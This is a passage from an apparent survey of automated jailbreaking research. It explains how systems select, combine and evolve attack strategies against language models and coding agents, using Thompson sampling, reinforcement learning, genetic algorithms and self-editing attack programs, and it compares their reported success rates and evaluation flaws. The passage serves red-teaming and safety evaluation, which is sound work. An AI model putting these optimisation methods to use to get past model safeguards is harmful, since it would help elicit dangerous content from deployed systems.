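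The memory labels also don't record which model a strategy worked on, although the results suggest that this matters. Misrepresentation, for example, accounted for 58.7% of successful strategies on GPT-4 and 37.2% on Gemini Pro. These shares are only a rough guide to each model's weaknesses, because a strategy can produce more successes if the planner picks it more often.

MemoAttack combines context with running statistics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, use Thompson sampling with two estimates for each stored skill. One is the chance that it will improve the judge's score, and the other is the chance that it will complete the jailbreak. This separates skills that get past an initial refusal from those that help only once the target has begun to cooperate. The program ranks skill m in situation x by

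U(m | x) = w₁ θ₁ + w₂ θ₂ + B(x, m)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are random draws from the two distributions, w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights, and B is an adjustment for context. B takes account of how well the skill matches the current prompt, whether it has recently made progress, and whether the program has just used it. Skills that the program has retired for poor results also lose some points, but they still get an occasional trial.

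The attacker model receives a shortlist of the highest-ranked skills, which it may combine, and lists the ones it used. The program updates the estimates for only those skills, then chooses again for the next prompt in its search tree. The estimates can therefore be wrong if the attacker model's list is inaccurate.

In a run of 400 requests against Qwen3.5, the average number of attempts per request fell from 19.74 to 10.92, measured over the latest 50 requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the growing memory. The program was adding skills as well as learning to choose among them, so the fall can't be credited to better choices alone.

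Taking a request's content into account doesn't always improve the choice of technique. In one test by Shukla and colleagues, the algorithms learned from five subject areas and were then tested on a sixth. Thompson sampling, which ignored the request's content, averaged 84.6%, while three algorithms that used the request's embedding averaged between 47.2% and 69.7%. The researchers suspect that the embeddings and the method of predicting success from them caused the lower averages.

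An algorithm that uses context also has to learn much more from the same number of trials. Labels may help RedAgent's planner because a language model starts with some information about which strategies suit which subjects, while a bandit algorithm has to learn this from results.

### A learned policy

Bandit methods usually score each technique on its own, but some techniques work better in sequence. *Formalization Driven LLM Prompt Jailbreaking via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes PASS, which trains a small neural network to choose the next rewriting step. PASS also has a knowledge graph of terms and symbols from earlier successful attacks, with their synonyms, definitions and relationships. The graph supplies material for the prompt but has no direct part in choosing the technique.

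PASS first finds the part of the graph that covers the request's category, such as cybersecurity. It selects relevant terms by embedding similarity, adds them to the request and sends the result to the target. If this fails, the network chooses what to try next. Its input is a list of numbers that describe, among other things, how close the current prompt is to the original request, which actions it has already used, and the length and tone of the target's responses.

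The network can choose among seven actions. Six rewrite the prompt in different ways, and the seventh restores the previous version, which is useful when a rewrite has lost the harmful aim. Another language model carries out the chosen action, and the loop continues until a judge accepts a response or ten rounds have passed.

The network learns by reinforcement. It gets a reward for success, with more for an early success, and a penalty if the prompt drifts from its original aim. To give credit to steps that prepare the way for later ones, training maximises the expected value of

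r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ is 0.9. An action that earns nothing itself but leads to a reward of 1 two rounds later is worth 0.81. A bandit that scored only the immediate result would give it nothing.

One part of the reward increases when the target's response contains fewer sensitive words. This might encourage discreet wording, but a full answer to a harmful request will often contain such words, so this part may work against the main aim.

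Wang and colleagues report success rates on AdvBench of 99.03% for DeepSeek-V3 and 92.94% for Qwen3 14B. Their judge's criteria for success include the use of formal symbols or technical terms, which PASS's rewriting tends to produce. The experiments don't test PASS without the graph or with the same seven actions picked at random, so it is impossible to tell whether the network learned a good order or whether ten rounds of this kind of rewriting would have worked in almost any order.

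## Evolving the stored techniques

A program that only chooses among stored techniques fails when none of them works on a request. REPRO partly avoids this limit by adding new strategies to its library. Seven systems from 2026 go further and apply mutation, crossover and selection to the stored techniques instead of to prompt text. Some evolve short written strategies, some skills, and some whole programs.

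### A smaller search space

A vocabulary of 10,000 common words allows 10,000^100, or 10^400, different 100-word prompts, nearly all of them nonsense. A store of 20 strategies allows only 2^20 combinations, or about a million, and a language model can turn most of them into a readable prompt.

These counts exaggerate the practical difference, because GPTFuzzer also uses a language model to make its changes and so rarely wastes queries on nonsense. The more useful advantage of a strategy is that it applies to many requests, while a change of wording may help only the prompt it was made for. Results from one request can therefore guide the search on the next.

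The drawback is a coarser search. It can only find techniques that combine stored strategies, so most of these systems can also add new strategies.

### Combining strategies

*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Mastermind, which attacks a target model through a conversation of up to ten turns. A planner model outlines the conversation, and an executor model writes each message. A controller model reads the target's reply and decides whether to continue, rewrite the message or stop. A rewritten message replaces the refused one in the conversation, so ten turns can take more than ten queries.

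Mastermind builds its store before the real test:

1. The planner attacks Llama 3.3 70B with 200 practice requests and no stored strategies, revising its plan after each failure.
2. After a success, a distiller model reads the conversation and writes down the general strategies behind it, leaving out the subject.
3. The program groups similar strategies by their embeddings, and the distiller merges each group, removing duplicates but keeping real variants.
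4. The program repeats the grouping and merging until the number of strategies settles.

For a new request, a genetic algorithm searches for a good combination of stored strategies. Each candidate is a row of ones and zeros, with one position per strategy. The first candidates are combinations that worked on similar requests. A candidate's score is the highest that a judge gives any reply in the conversation. A child copies each position from one of its two parents at random, and mutation then flips each position with a small probability.

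If one parent uses techniques A, C and D and the other uses B and C, the child always inherits C and has an even chance of inheriting each of A, B and D. It can get technique E only by mutation. In a large store, the mutation rate needs to be chosen carefully because combinations can soon become overcrowded. For example, if a combination uses three of 100 techniques and each technique has a 5% chance of being switched on or off, mutation adds about five techniques on average but removes one only about one time in seven.

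On 200 HarmBench requests and 15 models, Mastermind had an average ASR of 87%, compared with 70% for the best of four other multi-turn methods. On GPT-5, the hardest target, it succeeded on 60% of requests, compared with 44%. Three existing defences lowered its average on five of the models from 92% to between 80% and 87%.

Li and colleagues then added the components one at a time, using 50 requests against GPT-5.

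| Version | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Executor alone | 30 |
| With planner | 46 |
| With planner and controller | 56 |
| With planner, controller and stored strategies | 66 |

The store appears to add 10 points, which is five requests. But in a second experiment that varied the size of the store, the ASR with an empty store was about 36%. Li and colleagues don't explain why this differs from the 56% in the first experiment, so the store may add 10 points or 30. Neither experiment separates the effect of the genetic search from that of the stored strategies. Testing a version that tried random combinations, or used the retrieved ones unchanged, would show whether crossover and mutation help.

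The planner mattered at least as much as the store. Replacing DeepSeek V3 with Llama 3.3 70B as the planner cut the ASR on GPT-5 from about 65% to about 30%. Similarly, in AutoDAN-Turbo, a better attacker model was much more effective with the same 21 strategies.

### Growing a pool of strategies

Mastermind's store stops growing once the practice requests are finished. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 50 strategies and expands the pool to 200. Some new strategies come from public documents, online discussions and safety reports. Others come from crossover and 15 kinds of mutation, or from rewriting a strategy after analysing why it failed. The program discards any candidate that closely resembles an existing strategy and tests the rest on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. Candidates whose ASR reaches a set threshold join the pool.

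The test takes little compute, but it may reject useful strategies. A technique's instructions could be too complicated for a 7-billion-parameter model to follow but still work on a more capable one.

DARWIN applies up to three strategies in sequence to the same request, which allows 200³, or 8 million, sequences. It keeps a table in which T(i, j) is its preference for trying strategy j after strategy i has failed. After each attempt, it updates the entry by

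T(i, j) ← T(i, j) + α [ r + γ max T(j, k) − T(i, j) ]

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the maximum is over every possible next strategy k, and α and γ are constants. The program then rescales the row so that its entries are probabilities that add up to 1.

Every entry starts at 1/200, or 0.5%. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, one success raises an entry to about 9.5% after rescaling, while one failure hardly changes it, so the table changes mainly through successes. The table has 40,000 entries, but the budget of 60 queries allows at most 16,000 such updates over HarmBench's 400 requests, so most pairs of strategies are never tried.

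Even so, DARWIN succeeded on 93.7% of HarmBench requests against GPT-5.5 and 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best of six other methods reached 73.5% and 36.2% with the same budget. The researchers did not use the HarmBench requests to build the pool.

Qi and colleagues also compared DARWIN with a fixed pool of 200 strategies collected from outside sources. The fixed pool succeeded on 25.2% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6. But that version picked strategies at random, so the comparison mixes the effect of evolving the pool with the effect of choosing well from it. When the researchers removed the preference table but let the pool evolve, the attack success rate was 65.0%, so most of DARWIN's lead probably comes from what is in the pool and how the program refines it.

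Other tests started from the same 50 strategies, but each left out one source of new strategies. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ASR fell to 52.0% without outside sources, 56.5% without crossover and mutation, and 59.0% without the analysis of failures. Outside knowledge and evolution therefore seem to complement each other, with neither clearly more important.

### Building skills from shared failures

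DARWIN analyses failed attempts one at a time, whereas the second stage of JailbreakSkill looks for patterns across many failures. It groups the requests that the original 16 skills failed to solve within ten queries by risk category. For each category, it first tries skills evolved for other categories. If requests remain unsolved, a planner model reads the failed attempts together and describes the pattern. It then refines an existing skill, combines several, or invents a new one, and tests the result on the unsolved requests.

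Averaged over five models, the ASR rose from 56.7% before this second stage to 74.2% after it on AdvBench, and from 54.5% to 67.9% on HarmBench. But the query limit also rose, from ten per request to 30. When Wen and colleagues tested four other methods at both limits, the higher limit added 12 to 26 points on AdvBench and 10 to 22 on HarmBench. JailbreakSkill's gains of 17.5 and 13.4 points fall within these ranges, so the averages don't show that evolving skills is better than giving an ordinary method more queries. However, methods that start lower have more room to improve, which makes the comparison a little unfair to JailbreakSkill.

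The result on GPT-5.4 is much more convincing. JailbreakSkill's ASR on AdvBench rose from 13.9% to 62.5%, while the other four methods gained at most about 16 points from the extra queries. The original skills were evidently a poor match for this model, and the second stage found better ones.

### Revising a single document

*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves one short document of instructions for an attacker model on how to use a fixed set of seven attack tools. The targets are agents, in which a language model can edit files and call other programs, so a successful jailbreak may lead to a harmful action as well as a harmful answer.

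The researchers first measure how well each tool works alone on a set of training requests. The attacker model then works through the same requests, using any combination of tools. A stronger model reads these attempts in small batches and proposes a limited number of edits to the document.

A tool that the attacker model uses often will appear in many successful attempts, whether or not it helped. RedEvoAgent therefore credits only the last tool used before the successful query. This rule is crude, since an earlier tool may have contributed to the success, but it stops a popular tool from getting credit just for being present.

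The table compares four approaches on requests that were not used to write the document. Figures for Agent Security Bench (ASB) are success rates in percent. Figures for AgentHarm are average scores out of 100 for how far the agent carried out each harmful task. The target models ran in the products Claude Code and Codex.

| Test | Plain request | Best single tool | Attacker without document | Attacker with evolved document |
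|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, MiniMax M2.5 in Claude Code | 72.5 | 91.8 | 77.5 | 93.2 |
| ASB, MiniMax M2.5 in Codex | 63.2 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 92.8 |
| AgentHarm, DeepSeek V4 Flash in Claude Code | 47.7 | 67.9 | 34.3 | 74.3 |
| AgentHarm, MiniMax M2.5 in Claude Code | 9.2 | 18.6 | 15.4 | 20.8 |

Without the document, the attacker model did worse than its best tool in every row, and in one case worse than sending the plain request. The attacker was GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, and much of the document's value seems to come from its information about which tool works.

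Tests that left out parts of the method support this explanation. In the first row's setting, omitting the separate measurements of each tool cut the success rate from 93.2% to 76.9%, about the same as having no document. Omitting the recorded attempts cut it only to 85.0%, and omitting the credit rule only to 87.5%. A tester should therefore measure each tool separately before evolving anything.

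### Editing programs

A written strategy leaves the surrounding program unchanged. In *AutoRISE*, a coding agent can rewrite the program itself, including how it generates prompts, which techniques it combines and which technique it sends to which target. The agent reads the results of the last experiment, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong, edits the program and runs it for five minutes. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, calculates the score

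S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + categories + targets)

Success is the share of attempts that at least two of three judge models accept. Diversity measures how much the prompts differ, and novelty is the share of prompts that don't closely resemble any from the last three runs. The last two terms are the share of harm categories and the share of target models with enough successes.

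The extra terms can outweigh a gain in the success rate. Suppose a program has a success rate of 0.50, diversity of 0.40, novelty of 0.90, and the maximum for categories and targets, which gives it a score of 0.63. An edit that raises success to 0.55 but lowers novelty to 0.50 scores 0.62, so the agent would undo it. Even an unchanged program would tend to score lower on a second run, because its new prompts would resemble the old ones. The rule pushes the agent to keep finding new approaches, but it makes scores from different runs harder to compare.

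How much the agent invents depends on the targets. Against four moderately resistant models, three of the nine original techniques produced 90% of the successes. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the original techniques stayed at success rates of 1% to 2%. The agent then wrote two new techniques and changed the program to send each one to the model on which it worked. These two techniques produced 97% of the successes. In a separate test, an agent that could only adjust numbers or add templates did worse.

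*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to design complete red-teaming systems. In each generation, GPT-5 receives an archive of earlier designs and their results and writes several new ones. The program tests these on a few requests and adds only the best to the archive. Within six generations, this produced a system that succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against Llama 2 7B, 46 percentage points more than the better of the two starting systems.

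The search still relied heavily on human designs. When the researchers removed the better starting system, progress stopped after the second generation. The new designs also became repetitive. In one series of ten generations, every design used prompt templates and a genetic algorithm of its own. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's training data, which includes published red-teaming research.

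### Choosing parents by their offspring

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a much larger collection, 47 published methods turned into programs with a common interface so that a coding agent can change any part of them. The agent revises one method, combines two, or invents a new one. JailbreakSkill uses the same operations, but *RedDarwin* applies them to complete attack procedures, including searches and multi-turn conversations.

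A method that performs poorly may contain an idea that works well inside another method. RedDarwin therefore chooses parents for combination by how well their offspring have done. For each method i, it draws a random value from

Beta(1 + Σ R(c), 1 + Σ (1 − R(c)))

where the sums run over the method's offspring c, and R(c) is an offspring's average ASR on the models used for development. Methods with higher draws are more likely to become parents. This is Thompson sampling, with offspring in place of direct attempts.

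Suppose technique A succeeds on only 20% of requests, but its four offspring average 80%. A's distribution is then Beta(4.2, 1.8), with a mean of 0.70. Technique B succeeds on 60% of requests, but its four offspring average 50%, so its mean is 0.50. The program favours A, although B is the stronger attack. A technique with no offspring also has a mean of 0.50, but its draws vary so widely that it beats A about 30% of the time.

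Both parents get equal credit for a child, so a useless method can benefit from a strong partner. More children would correct this, but the experiment evaluated only 15 combinations. With two parents each, these provided 30 parent places for at least 47 methods, so there was little evidence for judging each method.

Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised their mean attack success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. The 15 methods made by combining existing ones outperformed the stronger of their source methods by an average of 10.7 percentage points, and ten newly invented methods averaged 83.2%. All these rates were measured on the same 50 AdvBench requests and four models that were used to guide the evolution.

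### Keeping changes and remembering failures

A system needs a rule for deciding whether to keep each new candidate. Most systems also save something from their failures.

| System | Keeps a change if | Saves from failures |
|---|---|---|
| DARWIN | Its ASR on a small model reaches a threshold | A rewritten strategy, if it passes the same test |
| JailbreakSkill | It solves at least one unsolved request | Failed attempts on requests that remain unsolved |
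| RedEvoAgent | It scores higher on a separate set of validation requests | Rejected versions and their scores, until it accepts a new version |
| AutoRISE | The combined score rises | Notes on every experiment |
| AgenticRed | It is the best of its generation | Failed prompts, so that later systems don't repeat them |
| RedDarwin | It beats its parents, or similar methods if it has none | Full records of the attempts |

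A rule that keeps every apparent improvement will also keep lucky changes. Suppose an original technique and four revisions are equally good, so only chance separates their scores. Each of the five is equally likely to score highest, so at least one revision will beat the original four times out of five. The winner's score will also be too high, because luck helped it win.

JailbreakSkill's rule is especially easy to satisfy. A skill with a 2% chance of success on each of 50 unsolved requests has a 64% chance of solving at least one. A library that grows this way can fill up with weak skills, although the statistics from JailbreakSkill's first stage should lower their ranking. Individual successes are also unreliable. When AutoRISE resent prompts that had worked on GPT-5.4, only about 29% worked again.

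DARWIN provides the best evidence that analysing failures helps, as it lost 19 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without that step. Removing failure analysis from REPRO caused no measurable loss, perhaps because its targets were less resistant and left few failures to learn from.

### Overfitting to the development models

A change can also be a real improvement on the requests and models used in development but fail to help elsewhere. In RedEvoAgent's AgentHarm test with MiniMax M2.5, for example, the fourth revision raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1, so the program accepted it. On the final test requests, the score fell from 28.8 to 20.8. There were only 20 validation requests, and the gain was equivalent to complete success on two more of them. The new version had replaced advice to try many different tools with advice to use two of them repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues suggest a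 more varied validation set as a remedy.

The documents carried over to other attackers and products. A document written for GPT-4o mini and Claude Code raised the ASB success rate from 83.3% to 90.6% with a smaller attacker model, and from 80.8% to 90.5% in Codex. The target model stayed the same in these tests.

JailbreakSkill's evolved skills had mixed results on new models. Wen and colleagues chose seven that had each solved many previously unsolved requests, and tried each skill once on every request in a new set. The average success rate was 36.2% on the models the skills had evolved against, 40.6% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 25.6% on GLM 5.2. The 40.6% is weak evidence of transfer because DeepSeek V4 Pro was already an easy target: the original skills had solved 98% of requests on it within ten attempts. On 55 requests from another test set, one evolved skill succeeded 70.9% of the time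 on both new models, while two others never succeeded on GLM 5.2.

RedDarwin offers the most detailed test. Ma and colleagues stopped the evolution and selected the methods with the highest development scores, five original and 11 evolved. On 50 new requests, the original methods had a mean ASR of 38.5% and the evolved ones 76.3%. But four of the seven models had been used in development. On the other three, the mean ASRs were 37.5% and 64.6%. Splitting the results by type of method shows where the losses occurred.

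| Methods | Development requests and models | New requests, same models | New requests, new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.2 | 39.2 | 37.5 |
| Revised | 85.1 | 78.9 | 66.1 |
| Combined | 97.7 | 95.2 | 71.6 |
| Invented | 97.2 | 85.0 | 55.1 |

The original methods also did worse on new requests, although the agent had not evolved them on the old ones, so harder requests or lucky selection must explain some of the decline. On new models, the original methods lost less than two points, the revised methods 13, the combined ones 24 and the invented ones 30. Methods that the agent had more freedom to design were fitted more closely to the development models.

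On Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the three new models, the evolved methods averaged 45%, no better than the 46% for the original methods. The evolved method that did best on this model had the second-lowest development score of the 11, which is a good reason to keep methods that seem weak. A coding agent that could choose and adapt methods from the whole collection succeeded on 80% of requests against the same model within ten queries.

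The choice of development models also affects how well the results transfer. AutoRISE tested the 200 best prompts from each of its two runs on five models that neither run had used. The table shows the ASR in percent.

| Development models | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moderately resistant models | 88.0 | 3.0 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 65.0 | 40.0 |
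| GPT-5.4 and o4-mini | 43.5 | 8.5 | 44.5 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 35.7 |

The first set did very well on GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of one of the development models, but poorly on the newer models. It succeeded on only 21% of attempts against Grok 4, compared with 86% against Grok 3, which was a development model. The second set had a lower average success rate but much more even results, perhaps because techniques that work on a strong model depend less on the peculiarities of one model family. But difficult development models aren't a complete solution. GPT-5.2 resisted more than 90% of the prompts in both sets, even though one set had evolved against the closely related GPT-5.4.

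## How knowledge-based and evolutionary methods compare

Most of the systems described so far beat the methods their developers tested them against, but studies rank the methods differently. AutoDAN-Turbo, which looks up written strategies, came second of eight methods in one study and last or next to last in another. How researchers run the tests can affect the results more than which method they use.

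### What a fair comparison needs

All the methods need the same judge, and it has to be accurate. *AutoRISE* reports a test of its judge, a panel of three models, on 1,100 responses that people had already labelled. With the panel's first scoring rubric, from the StrongREJECT benchmark, only 66.5% of the responses it accepted as harmful were harmful according to the human labels. The panel often accepted a response just because it engaged with a harmful topic. A new rubric, which asks whether the response would help someone do harm, raised this precision to 91.3%, but the share of harmful responses the panel missed rose from 9.4% to 14.0%.

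At these rates, for every 100 harmful responses there would be about 136 recorded successes under the first rubric and 94 under the second. The choice of rubric alone could therefore raise a method's ASR by almost half.

Even a good judge's mistakes add up over a long search. The published figures imply that the new rubric still accepted about 3.6% of the harmless responses in the two largest sets of labelled data. If every failed attempt had that chance of being counted as a success, the chance of at least one false success would be 31% after ten failures and 67% after 30. The real rates should be lower, because a judge seldom mistakes a flat refusal for compliance, but the errors favour methods that draw long, evasive answers.

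A fair comparison also requires equal query budgets, but these count only calls to the target. When Wen and colleagues allowed ten queries per request, TAP averaged 38.8 calls per request to its attacker and evaluator models, compared with 3.1 attacker calls for JailbreakSkill. TAP's extra calls matter to a tester who is short of computing power, but hardly matter to one limited mainly by access to the target.

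Building a knowledge store has a cost too. If it takes C queries and each request then takes q, the average cost over n requests is

q + C/n

To develop RedDarwin, Ma and colleagues evaluated 72 candidate methods on 50 requests and four models. This took at least 14,400 attacks, each of which can require many queries. Their main test with a ten-query limit covered 50 requests on three models, or 150 cases. Development therefore took at least 96 attacks per test case, none of which count towards the ten queries. This average falls as testers reuse the methods on more cases.

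The store and the test set should also have no requests in common. JailExpert meets this condition, although its records came from attacks on the same models it was later tested on. JailbreakSkill's first 16 skills meet it only in a narrow sense, because many published techniques became known for working on AdvBench or HarmBench, which gives a library of them an advantage on those test sets. The skills that JailbreakSkill evolves in its second stage don't meet the condition in the main results, which score them on the requests they were written to solve.

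### Results on older models

Wang and colleagues compared JailExpert with seven other methods on 110 requests and seven models, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A response counted as a success only if the judge gave it five out of five. They also published each method's attack success rate (ASR) divided by its average number of queries, from which readers can estimate how many queries each method used. ReNeLLM, one of the methods compared, rewrites a request and places it inside a ready-made scenario.

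| Method | Average ASR (%) | Approximate queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 38 | 160 |
| GPTFuzzer | 66 | 220 |
| ReNeLLM | 66 | 9 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 73 | 17 |
| JailExpert | 90 | 4.5 |

The unequal budgets favoured the other methods in this comparison. JailExpert's lead over AutoDAN-Turbo varied by model, from 39 percentage points on Llama 2 7B to eight on Llama 3 8B. On GPT-4, both methods succeeded on 76% of requests.

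The figure of 4.5 queries excludes those used to build the store. Some of JailExpert's records came from running GPTFuzzer, which probably used a few hundred queries on each request in the set used to build the store. Over only 110 test requests, the store would not have saved as many queries as it took to build.

The study also tested JailExpert with records from one source method at a time. The table averages the results for the five models with complete figures. CodeChameleon and Jailbroken are both collections of fixed transformations.

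| Source of the records | Source method itself (%) | JailExpert with its records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 70 | 61 |
| CodeChameleon | 50 | 50 |
| ReNeLLM | 68 | 69 |
| Jailbroken | 47 | 78 |
| All four together | – | 96 |

With records from three of the four sources, JailExpert succeeded about as often as the original method or somewhat less often, and the main gain was speed. On GPT-4 Turbo, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 56% of requests with roughly 280 queries each, while JailExpert, using only GPTFuzzer's records, succeeded on 52% with about 11. The large rise in ASR came from combining the four sources, partly because JailExpert then makes more attempts. ReNeLLM's row is less certain than the others because its published ASR and efficiency figures on two of the five models are identical to those for JailExpert with ReNeLLM's records, which could be a copying error.

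Evolutionary methods can also benefit from past successes. Wang and colleagues restarted GPTFuzzer on Llama 2 7B with 48 templates from its earlier successes instead of the 77 handwritten ones. GPTFuzzer then succeeded more often and used fewer queries, but was still much less efficient than JailExpert.

### JailbreakSkill and tree search

Wen and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison on eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every method used the same judge, ten-query limit and attacker model (Qwen2.5 7B). The methods in the last two rows use the same 16 skills and differ only in how the program orders them.

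| Method | AdvBench ASR (%) | HarmBench ASR (%) | Average queries, AdvBench | Average queries, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 32.7 | 39.7 | 8.12 | 7.28 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 33.6 | 29.6 | 8.11 | 8.26 |
| ReNeLLM | 59.1 | 53.6 | 5.84 | 6.26 |
| TAP | 70.9 | 54.6 | 5.60 | 6.74 |
| JailbreakSkill, random order | 63.9 | 60.7 | 5.98 | 6.24 |
| JailbreakSkill, ordered by past results | 72.0 | 68.1 | 4.14 | 4.63 |

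On AdvBench, JailbreakSkill was only 1.1 points ahead of TAP, and it was behind on three of the best-defended models. TAP averaged 53.2% on those models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and JailbreakSkill averaged 40.1%. The order reversed on HarmBench because TAP's average on the same models fell to 31.1%, while JailbreakSkill's stayed about the same at 40.7%. The choice of test set can therefore change which method appears to work better on well-defended models.

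Averages also hide some reversals. PAIR had the lowest average on AdvBench but the highest ASR of any method on GPT-5.4, at 29.4%.

With 30 queries, JailbreakSkill could add evolved skills. Across the five models in this test, it roughly matched TAP on AdvBench (74.2% to 75.1%) and led on HarmBench with 67.9%, ahead of ReNeLLM at 63.5% and TAP at 51.1%. But the methods no longer used the same attacker model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed JailbreakSkill's failures and wrote its new skills, while the other methods still relied on Qwen2.5 7B. Wen and colleagues withheld Claude from the other methods because it might have refused to write jailbreak prompts directly, so the test doesn't show how well TAP would have done with a more capable model.

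Neither this study nor the JailExpert study included plain repetition of the request as a baseline. It would have been a useful check, especially for the Llama 2 results, because Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repetition can work well on an old model.

### How much depends on choosing well

Comparing JailbreakSkill with its random-order version shows how much of its performance comes from the library and how much from ordering by past results. On HarmBench, the random-order version was 6.1 points ahead of TAP, and ordering by past results added 7.4. On AdvBench, the random-order version was 7.0 points behind TAP, and ordering added 8.1, which put JailbreakSkill 1.1 points ahead.

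These gains are modest because ten queries cover most of a 16-skill library. Wen and colleagues calculated the random-order results from the recorded outcome of each skill on each request. If m of the 16 skills work on a request, the chance that ten random picks include at least one of them is

1 − C(16 − m, 10) / C(16, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance is 62.5% if only one skill works, 87.5% if two do and 96.4% if three do. In a library of 160 skills, ten random picks would find a single working skill only 6% of the time. Good selection therefore matters much more in a large store.

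Ordering skills by past results also matters more when only a few skills work on a model. On MAGIC-14B, an open model that its developers trained by having an attacker and a defender improve together, ordering raised the AdvBench ASR from 71.3% with random order to 95.6%. This model alone accounts for three of the 8.1 points that ordering added to the average. On GPT-5.4, ordering raised the AdvBench ASR only from 10.2% to 13.9%, because hardly any of the original skills worked.

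Good ordering saves queries even when it doesn't change the outcome. On AdvBench it cut the average from 5.98 queries to 4.14.

### Why AutoDAN-Turbo's rank changes

AutoDAN-Turbo's results vary widely across studies. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports two of these results, using AutoDAN-Turbo as a baseline for a method without stored strategies.

| Test | Target models | AutoDAN-Turbo's ASR (%) |
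|---|---|---|
| Its developers' own test | Eight older models | 57.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven older models | 73 |
| Wen and colleagues, ten queries | Eight models, mostly recent | 33.6 and 29.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 91.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | Four recent models | 13.5 |

Differences in attacker model probably explain a good part of this. AutoDAN-Turbo's developers got their 57.7% with Llama 3 70B, and Hu and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, while Wen and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. In the developers' tests, switching to a smaller attacker with the same strategies lowered the ASR considerably.

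AutoDAN-Turbo may also have had too few queries to learn. Its developers let it try each request up to 150 times before it used any stored strategy. Wen and colleagues gave it two warm-up rounds, three learning rounds and at most six iterations, and every call to the target counted towards the query limit. If each round had six iterations, the five rounds would total 30, which matches the larger limit, and AutoDAN-Turbo would still have been warming up after ten queries, with no strategies to look up. JailbreakSkill's library was complete before the test began, so building it used none of the test's queries.

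The results at 30 queries fit this explanation. On the five models tested with both query limits, AutoDAN-Turbo's attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 26.5% to 52.5%, a larger gain than PAIR, TAP or ReNeLLM made.

The target model also matters, as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows. The judge is a less likely explanation for the difference between the first two studies, because Wang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both required the top score on a five-point scale.

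*AutoRISE* reports another figure, 13.6% on five models. The researchers got it by reusing a set of prompts that a version of AutoDAN-Turbo had written earlier, without changing them. The figure therefore measures how well old prompts carry over to new models, not how well AutoDAN-Turbo attacks a model when it can learn from the responses.

The 13.5% from Ma and colleagues comes from the widest comparison available. Before evolving anything, they measured all 47 published methods in their collection using the same 50 AdvBench requests, four models and judge. GPTFuzzer averaged 2.0%, AutoDAN-Turbo 13.5%, PAIR 18.5%, TAP 32.5% and Mastermind 40.5%. AutoDAN-Turbo and Mastermind both draw on stored strategies, but AutoDAN-Turbo did much worse than TAP while Mastermind did better. Mastermind can spread its attack over several turns, which may matter more than its stored strategies.

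These averages also depend heavily on which models are attacked. TAP succeeded on 96% of requests against DeepSeek V4 Flash but on only 8% to 14% against the other three models. DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged the responses, although a human check of some of them agreed closely with its verdicts.

### How much evolution adds

The clearest test of evolution is an experiment in *AutoRISE* that limited what the coding agent could change. Three versions started from the same nine techniques and ran for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. The first could change only numbers, such as how often the program used each technique. The second could also add new techniques as written templates. The third could rewrite any part of the attack program. The table shows the average ASR over the last 13 rounds and the best ASR in any round.

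| What the agent could change | Late average ASR | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Numbers and written techniques | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| The whole program | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The first version could only shift effort towards the techniques that worked, which is close to pure selection, and it soon stopped improving. The second could also add techniques, which helped a good deal, and the third could rewrite the program as well, which helped further. The second and third versions produced about the same number of new techniques, seven and eight, but the third could also combine several techniques in code to build a prompt and send different kinds of request to different techniques.

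The second and third versions differed less in their best rounds, which scored 0.83 and 0.85, than in their late averages. The second version had trouble sustaining its best level because the score also rewarded prompts unlike recent ones, and each new template looked new for only a round or two. A tester who wanted successful prompts and didn't care about novelty might therefore gain little from letting the agent edit the program.

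Each version also had only one run, on one moderately resistant model. The rounds within a run build on one another, so 30 rounds are much weaker evidence than 30 separate experiments. Repeating each version several times would show whether the ranking of the versions holds.

Ma and colleagues tested the same question with coding agents that could use, adapt or ignore a set of stored attack methods. The table shows how many of 20 requests each agent solved against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

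| Agent and methods | Within 1 query | Within 5 queries | Within 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Code, none | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-Code, original methods | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Kimi-Code, original and evolved methods | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Grok-Build, none | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok-Build, original and evolved methods | 1 | 9 | 10 |

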